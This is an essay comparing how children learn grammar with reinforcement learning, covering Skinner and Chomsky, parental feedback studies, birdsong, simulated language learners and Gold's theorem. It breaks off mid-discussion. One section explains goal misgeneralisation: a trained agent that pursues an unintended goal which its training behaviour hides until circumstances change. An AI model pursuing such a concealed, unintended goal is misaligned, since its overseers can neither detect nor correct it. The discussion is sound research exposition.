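# Learning from reward versus learning language from examples

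## Two ways of learning and the question between them

First-language acquisition is how children come to understand and speak the language of the people around them. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scored highly. Sutton and Barto (2018), in their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, call it the form of machine learning closest to the way humans and other animals learn. Grammar is an awkward case for that comparison because children seem to pick it up mostly by listening, and adults do little to reward them for getting it right.

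The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from cases like these that adults know things about their language that the sentences they heard as children do not settle, so part of that knowledge must come from the child's own make-up. One can make a similar argument about the goals that artificial agents never seem to form. Before comparing the arguments, we look at two learners simple enough to describe in full.

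One learner is a three-year-old whose father looks at the dog's empty bowl and asks, "Is the dog hungry?" That week she also hears "The dog is hungry", "Is Grandma here?" and a few thousand other sentences. Nobody tells her which of them are questions, or that "is" is an auxiliary, one of a small class of verbs that English speakers move to the front of a sentence to form a question. In time she asks questions, including many she has never heard.

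The other is a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which Sutton and Barto use as their introductory example. It plays X against an opponent who sometimes blunders. It keeps a table with one number for each board position, which is its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Positions with three Xs in a row get 1. Lost positions get 0, and so do full boards without a winner, because the designers decided to count a draw as no better than a loss. All other positions start at 0.5. The program usually makes the move that leads to the position with the highest number, but sometimes it makes a different move at random. As it plays, it shifts the number for an earlier position a little towards the number for the position that followed. After enough games, it plays well against that opponent.

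| | The child | The program |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner receives | Sentences, along with the situations in which people say them | Board positions, and a win or no win at the end of each game |
| Who produces the data | Other speakers | The program and its opponent, move by move |
| What the learner finds out about its own mistakes | Now and then a correction or a rephrasing, often nothing | A bad result, with no sign of which move caused it or which would have been better |

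The middle row is easy to overlook. A child who says very little still hears a lot of English, but a program that learns by playing games would have nothing to learn from if it made no moves, and different moves would have given it different games to learn from.

### What counts as evidence

A sentence that the child hears from a competent speaker is *positive evidence*, an example of what the language allows that gives no information about what it forbids. "Is the dog hungry?" shows that English speakers can form a question this way, but not whether they could also say "The dog hungry is?"

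*Negative evidence* is information that something is not allowed. It is direct when someone signals the error. Suppose the child says "I saw this penguin did what", an example from *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* (Pearl, 2021). Her mother might answer "No, you can't say that" or, more gently, "Right, you saw what this penguin did." Linguists call the gentler reply a recast. It works as a correction only if the child realises that her mother was correcting her wording rather than just rephrasing it. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of this feedback children get and what they do with it.

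Negative evidence is indirect when the learner infers it from never meeting a form. A child who has heard thousands of questions and never "The dog hungry is?" might conclude that the order is wrong. The inference is risky, since she has never heard most of the perfectly good sentences of English either. (Pearl uses "indirect" more widely and puts recasts there too, because the child has to work out what the parent meant. The narrower usage has the advantage of separating what another person supplies from what the learner concludes alone.)

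The child also has to *generalise*, or apply what she has learned to cases she has not met. Her data fit more than one rule for turning a statement into a question. She might conclude that the first auxiliary in the sentence moves to the front, or that the auxiliary of the main clause does. Both rules give the same question for "The dog is hungry". For "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first-auxiliary rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the main-clause rule gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" The example is adapted from Chomsky. According to Dupre's *Innateness and Language*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody observes children making the mistake that the first-auxiliary rule predicts, though linguists disagree about how rarely children hear the longer sentences that would show which rule is right.

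If her data fit both rules, something else makes her prefer one of them. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. The term does not imply any particular source for the preference. Pearl points out that "prior" does not mean "innate", since a child may bring to a new piece of grammar something she learned last year from another piece.

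Dupre adopts a definition of "innate" on which a trait is innate to the extent that we cannot explain its features as picked up from the environment. Such a trait need not be present at birth. Linguistic nativists, including Chomsky, add that the innate part is specific to language. Their opponents also think children have a good deal of built-in equipment, for spotting patterns and inferring what other people think and intend, but hold that this equipment serves many kinds of learning.

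An *innate exclusion* is stronger than a bias. A learner has one if its built-in structure, rather than contrary experience, prevents it from ever adopting some generalisation. A child with a bias towards the main-clause rule could still give it up after hearing enough sentences that contradicted it, but a child with an innate exclusion of the first-auxiliary rule could not adopt that rule whatever she heard.

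### Learning from a score

*Reward* is a number that scores what a learner did without indicating what it should have done. Sutton and Barto explain that this distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where every training example is labeled with the correct response. The child fits neither description very well, because the sentences she hears carry no labels or scores. But each sentence is an example of what a competent speaker does, and the tic-tac-toe program never gets examples of competent play.

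Low reward corresponds only loosely to direct negative evidence, and high reward only loosely to positive evidence. "You can't say that" marks a form as outside the language, but a loss doesn't show that any move was forbidden, since every move was legal and some were probably good. The program has to work out which of its moves, and which of its stored numbers, to change because of the result, a problem called *credit assignment*. A won game is produced by the program itself and scored afterwards, so it isn't an example from someone who knows how to play.

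The program's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in situation s. Here the policy is to look up the positions that each available move would lead to and take the best one, with a small chance of doing something else. Trying actions other than the currently preferred ones is called *exploration*. The program needs it because an action that is never tried never receives a score, so a program that always made the move it currently rates highest could permanently miss a better one. The child, by contrast, can learn that a form is good English by hearing it, without having to try it herself.

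Tic-tac-toe is simple enough for the program to use a table, but a table does not generalise. A position the program has never reached keeps its initial value of 0.5, however closely it resembles positions the program has met many times. Larger problems have too many situations for a table, so engineers replace it with a function that has fewer adjustable parameters than there are situations, now usually a neural network. Adjusting the function after one situation also changes the program's behaviour in others, including ones it has never seen.

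Two settings of a network's parameters can perform equally well in training and quite differently afterwards. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which one training reaches depends on the network's inductive biases and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. As with the child, these biases can have more than one origin. Sutton and Barto remark that what an agent brings to a task at the start may come from earlier experience with related tasks, or from design or evolution. Only biases from design or evolution would be anything like innate.

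Linguists mostly invoke inductive bias to explain why children get things right, while AI safety researchers tend to treat it as a hazard. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on a theory of Bayesian inference in which learning can sometimes favor a simpler, less accurate model over an accurate but more complicated one. It warns that a system meant to learn something as complicated as human values could instead learn a simplistic and dangerous alternative.

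### Three things called a goal

Of these terms, "goal" causes the most trouble. Sutton and Barto use "agent" for any learner that acts on its surroundings. In their usage, the reward signal defines the goal of the learning problem, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. This convention works well for designing algorithms, but it hides two differences.

The reward signal can differ from what the trainers intended. For example, someone who wants a chess program to win might give it points for capturing pieces. Sutton and Barto warn against this because the program might find ways to take pieces even if it loses the game as a result.

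A difference between the reward and the designer's goal is not always a mistake. Because an agent has limited time and information, it may get closer to what its designer wants if the reward directs it at something else. The textbook's example is taste. Animals cannot observe their own evolutionary fitness or assess the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution, the designer in this analogy, gave them a reward for certain tastes instead. That reward guides them tolerably well in surroundings like those of their ancestors but can do harm elsewhere.

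A trained agent can pursue a goal that differs from both the reward signal and the goal its trainers intended. For example, a neural network might learn tic-tac-toe against an opponent who never defends the left-hand column, and win every game by filling that column. The trainers want it to win, and they correctly set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The network's play could be described equally well as directed at winning or at filling the left-hand column. Playing it against someone who defends that column but leaves the top row open would help distinguish the two. If the network completes the top row, winning was the better description. If it passes up that win to take another left-hand square, its play was directed at the column, even though nobody wanted that and filling the column was never rewarded as such.

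A *goal*, in this sense, is what an agent's behaviour is directed at, as shown by what it keeps bringing about when circumstances change. Shah and colleagues similarly define an agent's behaviour in some setting as consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well. This definition does not require the network to contain a representation of the goal or anything like a desire for it, so one can speak of a program's goals without settling what, if anything, goes on inside it. But because several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, a record of what the agent did in training may not show which goal it has.

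Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its trainers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that still steers competently round obstacles but heads for the wrong place. If an agent instead acts incompetently in the new situation, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the problem capability misgeneralisation. The remedies differ too. Planning with a better model of how the world works should help an agent make fewer mistakes, but if the agent has the wrong goal, it may only become better at pursuing that goal.

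Much of the literature uses two terms where three are needed. *CoinRun* (2023), for instance, contrasts an agent's "intended objective" with its "behavioral objective", and equates the intended objective with the true reward. That is harmless when the reward captures what the trainers wanted. When it does not, the reward signal, the intended goal and the acquired goal need separate terms. An agent could conceivably come to pursue the reward number for its own sake, but this is one of many goals it might acquire, and training it with a reward does not establish that it has acquired this one.

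### The question

Children avoid certain errors without being corrected, and many linguists infer that something innate excludes the rules that would produce those errors. Suppose a reward-trained agent never seems to form a certain goal, even though its training never penalised that goal. Can we likewise infer that the agent cannot form it?

A yes would matter in practice, because trainers would not need to test for a goal that their system could not form. But "never penalised" covers two different histories. The agent may never have acted on the goal, so there was nothing to score, or it may have acted on it throughout and earned as much reward as it would have by pursuing the intended goal, like the network with its left-hand column. "Nobody corrected" is similarly ambiguous for language, since adults may let an error pass or the child may never make it. It is also harder to establish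 that a goal never forms than to establish the same about a grammatical rule. A child who used the first-auxiliary rule would reveal it by asking a single long question, whereas an agent with an unintended goal may behave as intended until its circumstances change in the particular way that would expose the goal.

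## Do children learn grammar without reward?

The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought children do not learn grammar without reward. In his 1957 book *Verbal Behavior*, he treated speech as behaviour like any other, which people learn and keep up because of its consequences.

Skinner's model was a rat in a box. When the rat presses a bar, it gets a food pellet, and it then presses the bar more often. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer. If pellets come only when a light flashes, the rat learns to press only then, and an experimenter who changes the requirements step by step can shape quite elaborate behaviour in a short time. Anything that regularly accompanies food can also become a reinforcer, and Skinner put money and approval in this class.

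He explained speech in the same way. "Pass the salt" is behaviour that brings salt. A visitor who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to features of the painting, much as the rat responds to the light. Children come to talk like the adults around them because those adults reinforce some utterances and not others. A child alone in the nursery can also reinforce her own speech. When she makes a sound she has heard other people make, the resemblance reinforces it.

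Chomsky (1959) objected in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* that Skinner's terms had a clear meaning in the laboratory but lost it outside. Chomsky quotes Skinner as expecting little trouble in moving from rats to people because the laboratory results had proved "surprisingly free of species restrictions". But a visitor looking at a painting might say that it clashes with the wallpaper or that it hangs too low. Skinner could only say that a different property of the painting controlled each response, and nobody can tell which property until the visitor speaks. "Reinforcement" is similarly unclear. In Skinner's book, readers in later centuries can reinforce a writer, and parents can be reinforced by words they only imagine hearing in their baby's babbling. Chomsky argued that if the reinforcing event need not reach the speaker or even happen, calling something reinforcing means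 only that the person likes it or wants it.

Skinner defined a reinforcer by its power to strengthen behaviour, so reinforcement produces learning by definition. The claim that learning *requires* reinforcement could be false, and Chomsky collected evidence against it. Once food was placed in a maze, rats that had already explored it without food made far fewer errors than rats new to it. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when all they got for it was thirty seconds of looking out of a window. Immigrants' children often learn a second language perfectly from other children in the street, while their parents do not, despite being motivated and practising hard.

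The animal evidence is weaker against Skinner than it looks, because much of it counts against the theory that a reinforcer must reduce a drive such as hunger. Skinner rejected that theory, as Chomsky mentioned in passing. A follower of Skinner could call the view from the window a reinforcer. Chomsky answered that anyone who postulates a new reinforcer whenever learning occurs has stopped making a testable claim. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what happens between parents and children, and Chomsky had no recordings of families to go on. He accepted that reinforcement was one important factor in learning a language, along with observation, curiosity and the child's own make-up, and he thought nobody had evidence for how much each contributed.

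### What parents approve of

In a 1970 study, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for evidence that parents shape children's grammar by reinforcement. Brown's group at Harvard had recorded three children, known in the literature as Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents at home. Brown and Hanlon picked out the replies in which a parent signalled approval ("That's right", "Very good") or disapproval ("That's wrong") and checked whether the child's preceding sentence had been grammatical. If parents were reinforcing grammar, approval should have followed grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones.

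Eve's and Sarah's mothers responded to whether what their child said was true, not to whether it was grammatical. When Eve said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother answered "That's right." Sarah's sentence "There's the animal farmhouse" was grammatical, but her mother objected because the building was a lighthouse.

Being understood, as well as approval, could reward a child for a good sentence, so Brown and Hanlon made a second comparison. A well-formed question, for example, might get a useful answer when a garbled one would not. They took constructions that a child was producing in both a mature and a primitive version during the same period, and counted how often the parent's reply showed understanding. The rates were about the same for both versions. *Theories of grammar and language acquisition*, a textbook chapter, cites this result and the observation that parents seldom correct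 grammar and mostly respond to the content of what their children say.

Brown found it mildly paradoxical that parents train their children in truth and not in syntax, yet usually produce adults whose speech is "highly grammatical but not notably truthful". He was joking, but his point counts against the idea that parental approval simply strengthens whatever it follows, since that would make adults very honest and bad at grammar.

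This is evidence against only one kind of reward. A parent's "That's right" competes with other rewards, and a child who falsely denies having eaten the biscuits may benefit from the lie. Nor had anyone measured how truthful Adam, Eve and Sarah became. Brown and Hanlon had shown that, in three families, neither explicit approval nor successful communication depended much on grammar. They had not claimed that parents never give children information about their errors, though later writers have often cited the study as proof of this.

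In 1962, Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who understood complicated English sentences but had never been able to speak, because a congenital disorder affected his control of the muscles involved. Nobody could have reinforced his grammatical utterances, since he made none. Adults could still have praised him for following instructions, but any such reward was for understanding language, whereas Skinner's account was about reward shaping speech.

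### Repetitions and reformulations

Parents do react to grammatical errors in less obvious ways than giving or withholding approval. In 1984 Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, Rebecca Treiman and Maita Schneiderman reported on 40 mothers talking with their children, who were aged two to five. The mothers of the two-year-olds repeated 20.8% of their children's ungrammatical sentences, often correcting the mistake, compared with 12.0% of the grammatical ones. Mothers of the older children showed no such difference.

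In 2003, Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark searched transcripts of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two French, for reformulations, in which an adult repeats what the child said but corrects the error. Adults reformulated about half of the youngest children's utterances that contained errors. They did this at similar rates for mistakes of pronunciation, word choice and syntax, and much more often than they repeated error-free utterances. The children paid attention to the reformulations. They used the corrected words in their next turn or acknowledged them with a "yeah", and they protested when the adult had misunderstood them.

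An experiment also supports this. In 1997 Matthew Saxton taught five-year-olds invented verbs with irregular past tenses. The children were more likely to use the right form when an adult said it directly after their mistake than when they simply heard it. Saxton argued that hearing the two forms side by side shows the child a contrast.

Gary Marcus made a well-known argument in 1993 that this feedback is too noisy to be enough for learning grammar. Parents let many errors pass and repeat many correct sentences, so a child can learn very little from a single reply. He calculated that a child would have to say the same sentence more than 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical.

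A rough calculation from the 1984 percentages makes the size of that number less surprising. Suppose a two-year-old is undecided about a sentence she has just said, and her mother repeats it. A repetition is 0.208/0.120, or about 1.73 times, as likely after an ungrammatical sentence as after a grammatical one. The odds that the sentence is bad therefore rise from 1:1 to 1.73:1. More often the mother does not repeat it. Then the odds are lower by a factor of 0.792/0.880, which is 0.90. If the sentence really is ungrammatical, the average gain in the logarithm of the odds, each time the child says it, is

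0.208 × ln(1.73) + 0.792 × ln(0.90) ≈ 0.031.

To be 95% sure that her sentence is ungrammatical, the child needs odds of 19:1, or log odds of ln(19), about 2.94. She would have to say the sentence roughly 95 times and keep track of the replies.

Both figures assume that the child judges one sentence at a time. But she might be wondering whether "falled" is a word, or whether verbs like "fall" take "-ed", and then she can pool the replies to many different sentences. Reformulations are also more informative than bare repetitions, because the changed word marks the mistake. So the figure of 85 is a poor estimate of how much feedback a sensible learner would need.

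Pooling does not answer Marcus's second objection, which is that no single kind of feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error, and yet all typical children learn to talk. This fits the 1984 study, in which the effect faded after age two, and it also fits the anthropological evidence. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, which defends a modern version of Skinner's approach, reports that parents in Western Samoa did not simplify their speech for young children, and that in some other cultures parents do not address children directly until the children begin to speak. Those children may still get replies from siblings and neighbours. But if reformulation were necessary, one would expect children who got little of it to end up with visibly defective grammar.

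Even if reformulations do help, they would still not be rewards. Suppose a child says "She falled down" and hears "Yes, she fell down." The reply gives her the correct form, whereas a reward would only have scored the sentence she said. The reply is more positive evidence, given at a useful moment, and it corrects her only if she sees it as a correction. James Morgan, Katherine Bonamo and Lisa Travis argued in 1995 that children may well take a reformulation as another way of saying the same thing.

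The "Yes" is the only part of that reply that resembles a reward. A learner that strengthened whatever came before approval would become more likely to repeat the mistake "falled".

### Where consequences do the teaching

The evidence for reward is much better for some other parts of learning to talk than it is for grammar. In 2003 Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West studied eight-month-olds who were still babbling. They asked one group of mothers to smile, move closer and touch the baby immediately after it made a sound. Mothers in a second group did the same things equally often, but on a schedule taken from the first group, so the timing of their responses was unrelated to what their own babies were doing. This yoked control separates the effect of the timing from the effect of getting attention.

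Only the first group of babies changed. Their babbling included more fully voiced vowels and more syllables with the quick transition from consonant to vowel that adult speech has, and the improvement lasted after the mothers went back to behaving normally. The mothers had responded with smiles and touches, so the babies had no new sounds to copy, which makes this a very clear case of social reinforcement. In a 2008 follow-up, Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade had mothers respond with speech instead, and the babies shifted towards the sound patterns in that speech, again only when its timing depended on their own babbling. In that study, the mothers' responses were both consequences of the babbling and examples to learn from.

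Requests also have consequences, which give a child a reason to learn the right words. A child who wants milk and says "milk" usually gets it, but if she says "truck" she may get a truck or confuse her parent. She can learn much less about syntax this way. The psychologist Martin Braine described trying to correct his small daughter, who kept asking for "other one spoon". He got her to repeat "the other spoon" word by word, and she then said, "Other spoon. Now give me other one spoon?" Her father already knew which spoon she wanted, so the exchange gave her no practical reason to drop the "one".

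Reward can shape the sounds a baby makes and the words a toddler uses. It has less influence when several forms would get the same result, and many grammatical errors get the same result as the correct form.

### Birdsong

Only male zebra finches sing, and how they learn their song seems to fit both Skinner's view and Chomsky's. A young male listens to an adult, usually his father, then practises for weeks, starting with something like babble and ending with a close copy of what he heard. Nobody feeds him for singing well. Chomsky used birdsong against Skinner for this reason. He cited the ethologist W. H. Thorpe, who had reported that some birds learn features of their song before they can produce a full song, and classed this as learning without reward.

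That still looks correct for the listening stage, but practising is different. In the 1960s Masakazu Konishi showed that white-crowned sparrows that had heard an adult's song, but lost their hearing before they started to practise, never reproduced it. The birds had to hear their own attempts, presumably to compare them with the song they remembered.

Two 2025 studies in *Nature* bear on how the comparison works. Both measured dopamine, a chemical messenger, in young zebra finches as they practised singing. In reward experiments, dopamine typically rises when an outcome is better than the animal expected and falls when it is worse. Kasdin and colleagues recorded it in Area X, a part of the basal ganglia specialised for song. Dopamine rose after a bird sang a syllable closer to its eventual adult version than its recent attempts had been, and fell after attempts that were further away. The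 signal also predicted later changes in the song. Qi and colleagues likewise found that dopamine followed the quality of the song from one rendition to the next, and that young birds needed dopamine signalling in this region to learn their song.

The natural reading is that the adult's song supplies a template, and an evaluation inside the young bird's brain, which is very like a reward, then trains its singing by trial and error. Skinner had something close to this in mind for the child alone in the nursery. Chomsky thought that idea was empty because Skinner had no evidence of the reinforcement apart from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. In the bird, experimenters can measure dopamine after a syllable and then see whether the song changes as predicted, so they can identify the reinforcement independently of its effect on behaviour, as Chomsky demanded.

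Children could plausibly learn pronunciation this way. A child can remember how "spoon" sounds when her father says it and adjust her mouth until her own version matches. Grammar is harder, because a zebra finch ends up singing one song that it has heard, while a child produces sentences that nobody has said to her, so she has no remembered version to compare them with. To evaluate "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" without feedback from others, she would have to check it against a grammar, and we are trying to explain how she gets that grammar. An internal reward might help her to speak as well as she already understands, but she could not learn from it alone which rule English uses to form questions.

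### Rewarding artificial learners for being understood

Researchers cannot remove all reward or all examples from a child's life, but they can remove either one in a simulation. This lets them separate the effects of reward and examples. The simulated learners are not children, though, and their success shows only that a kind of learning is possible.

In *Simulated Language Learning from Communicative Goals and Linguistic Input*, Zhu, Bisk and Neubig (2022) built a game for two neural networks. A speaker, standing in for the child, is given a photograph and describes it. A listener, standing in for the parent and already trained on English captions, has to pick the right photograph from a set. The speaker gets a positive reward if the listener picks correctly, a negative one if it picks the wrong photograph, and a small penalty if its confidence is too low to pick. The listener can also offer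 a correct caption for the speaker to imitate. Zhu and colleagues trained some speakers on rewards, some on captions, and some on both.

Reward made the speakers better at being understood. When speakers learned from captions alone, the listener chose correctly at most about 60% of the time, and speakers that also received rewards did considerably better. In a harder version of the game, with more similar photographs, speakers with rewards reached 74% and those without reached 59%. But the speaker that got only rewards needed about 400,000 training steps before it improved much, and its English became less fluent as training went on, apparently because it settled on a few words that worked. The captions made the speakers fluent, although the fluency score was based on how natural another language model rated the sentences, so it is only a stand-in for grammar. Zhu and colleagues open with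 a drawing that suggests why a speaker can be understood without being fluent. In it, a child describes a shape with the words in the wrong order, and the adult still understands her.

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) set up something closer to a conversation. Their "child" was a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with about 2.9 million adjustable parameters. They first trained it to predict the next word in about 725,000 words of real speech from American parents to babies up to a year old. Then it talked with Google's Gemini, which they instructed to behave like an ordinary parent at play. Each conversation ran for 25 turns in one of around 200 imagined settings, such as a morning with a box of fabrics and plastic spoons. Gemini also scored each of the "child's" utterances from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to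 understand, and this score served as the reward.

The "child" became easier to understand, and its utterances grew more similar to those of real 20-month-olds, although nobody had trained it on children's speech. Its syntax did not improve. Xu and colleagues measured how well the network's internal representations grouped words into nouns, verbs and other classes. The correlation with the true classes was 0.35 both before and after the conversations. On a test of forming the plural or past tense of invented words, such as "wugs" for more than one "wug", the network got 5 of 11 items right before and 4 of 11 after. With so few items, a difference of one is not meaningful, but both scores are below chance. Its scores on tests of word meaning did not consistently improve either.

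The experiment does not show that reward cannot teach syntax, because Xu and colleagues never rewarded grammar. They instructed Gemini that an utterance need not be well formed to count as intelligible. The network also stopped learning to predict the parent's words during the conversations, so it could learn from the new sentences it heard only through the score. The evidence that it became more intelligible comes mostly from Gemini's scores, which were also used as the rewards, and GPT-4's scores for 125 of the utterances agreed only moderately well with Gemini's. The experiment does support a narrower conclusion that is more relevant to children, which is that a reward for being understood need not improve a learner's syntax if the learner can be understood without good syntax.

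What if the learner gets rewards and good examples in the same exchange, as a child does when an adult reformulates what she said? Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, tested this for vocabulary. They gave an untrained "student" network the first five tokens of a sentence, a token being a word or a piece of one, and let it continue. A "teacher", the same kind of network after full training, continued the same sentence as a demonstration. Both continuations then received a reward that depended on the student's age, which Ma and colleagues counted in training steps. A third model estimated the step *n̂* at which a normally trained network would produce text of that quality, and the reward for text produced at step *n* was

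r = log(n̂ / n).

The student received a positive reward for text that was advanced for its age and a negative reward for the same text much later, just as a toddler's first words are welcome at twelve months but would be worrying at five years. Between these rewards, the student kept learning by ordinary next-token prediction, with three prediction updates for each reward update.

On text chosen to resemble what children encounter, a student network trained only by prediction took about 870 steps to half-learn the typical common word, meaning that its surprise at the word had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level. Adding the student's own rewarded attempts reduced this only to about 790 steps. Adding rewarded demonstrations alone reduced it to about 400, and adding both reduced it to about 130. On a second collection, made up of books, adding rewarded attempts alone made the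 student slightly slower than prediction alone. When the teacher avoided 40 chosen words, the student learned those words later.

Scoring the student's own attempts did little until it also had good examples to copy. With both, reward greatly sped up learning but hardly changed the end result, because the students trained by prediction alone caught up in vocabulary and did equally well on later tests of language understanding. The study concerned words, not grammar, and some of the head start must come from the teacher, which had already been trained for 100,000 steps. Ma and colleagues warn against applying the results to children.

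More recent experiments still do not show that reward helps language models learn grammar. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on no more text than a child might plausibly encounter, added a track for interactive learning in 2025. In the same year, Stöpler and colleagues rewarded a model when a listener could use its message to answer a question. The reward carried some information about whether the message was grammatical, but training on it did not improve the model's results on linguistic tests. Padovani and colleagues trained a small model on dialogue and then rewarded it for more communicative replies, with mixed and sometimes harmful effects. A better reward, or a model that starts from a different level, might help more.

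### Sutton's claim about infants

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the reinforcement learning textbook, has argued that the emphasis on examples is wrong. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he denied that children begin by imitating. He sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes, trying things to find out what happens. They may want to make the sounds their mothers make, he said, but "there's no targets" for the actions that would produce those sounds. He holds that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for control by trial and error, but none for imitation, and he regards language as a thin layer on top of these processes.

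He is right about targets, and people who talk loosely about imitation tend to miss this point. A baby hears "mama" but gets no example of the tongue and lip movements that produce it, so she has to discover them. In the babbling experiments, infants changed their sounds in response to consequences, and the finch studies show how practice guided by an internal evaluation could work.

The finches are also a problem for Sutton. A young male practises by trial and error, but he ends up singing a copy of a particular adult's song, and that song determines what counts as success. He is imitating in the ordinary sense of the word, so evidence of trial and error does not rule out learning from an example. Patel made a related point about Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so people must learn it from their elders. Sutton agreed, but replied that such learning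 is a small addition to what humans share with other animals. That may be a fair description of animal life in general, but it is not much help in explaining how children learn English grammar, which other animals do not learn.

Grammar also doesn't fit comfortably on the trial-and-error side of Sutton's own division. He counts prediction as a basic process, in which an animal observes that one thing followed another. A child who listens to her father and learns to expect an adjective somewhere after "Is the dog" is doing this. Nobody has told her what to say, and she has not had to act or receive a reward. Sutton's objection to imitation is therefore compatible with the view that children learn grammar by listening. Even if imitation is mathematically a special case of reinforcement, the sentences a child overhears are not consequences of what she did.

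### Which parts of "unrewarded" hold

There is reasonably good evidence that parents do not base their approval on a child's grammar, though the best-known study had only three children. A child's errors do affect what happens next. Two-year-olds hear more repetitions and reformulations when they make mistakes, and a badly garbled request will fail. But a reformulation gives the child an example, and a request succeeds when someone understands it, so neither is a reward for good grammar.

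"Without reward" could also mean that no reward is involved at all, including any that the child's own brain produces. This is probably wrong for the sounds of speech. For grammar, nobody has a measurement comparable to the dopamine recordings in finches, and an internal reward may turn out to help children use rules they have partly learned. The case against reward as the *source* of those rules is stronger. It does not depend on how often parents correct their children, because a reward, like a correction, can only follow something the learner does, and children seem not to make the errors that interest Chomsky most. A child who never asks "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" gives her parents no such error to respond to, so whatever steered her away from the first-auxiliary rule must have done so before they could reply.

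## How learners rule out sentences nobody told them were wrong

If a child's grammar allows too much, she may never hear a sentence that proves it wrong, as she eventually would if it allowed too little. Suppose she notices that people shorten "is" in "He's taller than she is" and concludes that they may shorten it anywhere. Her rule also allows "He is taller than she's", which English speakers reject. But every "he's" and every unshortened "is" she hears fits the rule, because it permits shortening without requiring it. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) use this example in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* to explain why many linguists have thought that children could not recover from such a rule without correction, and that something innate must therefore stop them from adopting it.

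Questions raise the same problem. A child might decide that any auxiliary can move to the front. From "The man who is tall is in the room", her rule produces the correct "Is the man who is tall in the room?" but also the incorrect "Is the man who tall is in the room?" Every correct question she hears fits the rule, so none gives her a reason to drop it. A child who always moves the first auxiliary would produce only the incorrect version from this sentence, but hearing the correct one may not make her drop her rule either. *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (Crain and Nakayama, 1987) points out that she could add a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary and keep the old rule as another way of asking. To drop the old rule, she would have to assume that each statement has only one matching question, but languages often have several ways of saying the same thing.

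### Gold's theorem

In 1967 the mathematician E. Mark Gold formalized the problem. In his model, a language is a set of strings of words. The learner receives an endless list of strings from one language, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and every string of the language appears at least once. After each string, the learner guesses a grammar. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, it always guesses the same correct grammar. It need not know that it has reached that point. A class of languages is learnable in this sense if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the list.

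Gold proved that no learner can succeed on a class that contains all the finite languages and even one infinite language. Suppose an opponent chooses the order in which the learner hears the infinite language's strings, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The opponent repeats s₁ until the learner guesses the language that contains only s₁. The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail on that finite language. The opponent then alternates s₁ and s₂ until the learner guesses the language with just those two strings, then adds s₃, and so on. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, as required, but the learner keeps changing its guess forever. A learner that avoided this by settling on the infinite language would fail whenever the true language was finite. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, quote Gold's remark that if the guess is too large, "the sample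 will never tell you you're wrong".

Gold proved that no learner can learn every finite language and also an infinite one from positive evidence alone. People often misstate this theorem, as Perfors (2008) does in *Learnability, representation, and language* by summarising it as showing that only finite languages are learnable from positive evidence. English is infinite, yet a learner that answers "English" whatever it hears will learn it. Gold also showed that much larger classes of languages become learnable if someone labels each string as inside or outside the language, which gives the learner negative evidence.

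Nobody disputes that a learner with only positive evidence therefore needs some restriction, but the restriction need not be knowledge of grammar. In 1985 Robert Berwick suggested that children start with the smallest language that fits what they have heard, and move to a larger one only when a new sentence forces them to. Such a learner never guesses a language that is too large, so it never needs correction. Perfors objects that real children are not this cautious. They say things like "Who deaded my kitty cat?", and Crain and Nakayama cite evidence that mistakes of this kind begin at about three and last until at least seven. Children evidently adopt some rules that are too broad and later give them up.

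### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's case for something innate, which linguists call the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, does not rest on Gold's theorem. For questions, a version strong enough to yield an innate exclusion runs as follows:

1. Children come to form questions by the main-clause rule.
2. The sentences they hear before then fit the first-auxiliary rule equally well.
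3. A learner with only general-purpose abilities would not reliably arrive at the main-clause rule from those sentences.
4. So something else steers children towards it.
5. Children did not learn that something from other sentences.
6. So it is innate.
7. It makes the first-auxiliary rule impossible for them to adopt, and not merely less likely.

Perfors insists on premise 5 because many presentations leave it out. Showing that a child needs some abstract knowledge to learn a rule does not show that she was born with it. Premise 7 gets even less attention, although the argument needs it to get from an innate preference to an innate exclusion.

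Crain and Nakayama's experiment bears mainly on premise 1. They tested thirty children aged between 3 years 2 months and 5 years 11 months. One experimenter worked a doll of Jabba the Hutt, from *Star Wars*, and the other told the child what to ask him, for example "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The child then asked the question, and the first experimenter had Jabba look at a picture and answer yes or no. After three simple practice questions, each child had to form six long ones, all with a relative clause such as "who is watching Mickey Mouse" inside the subject.

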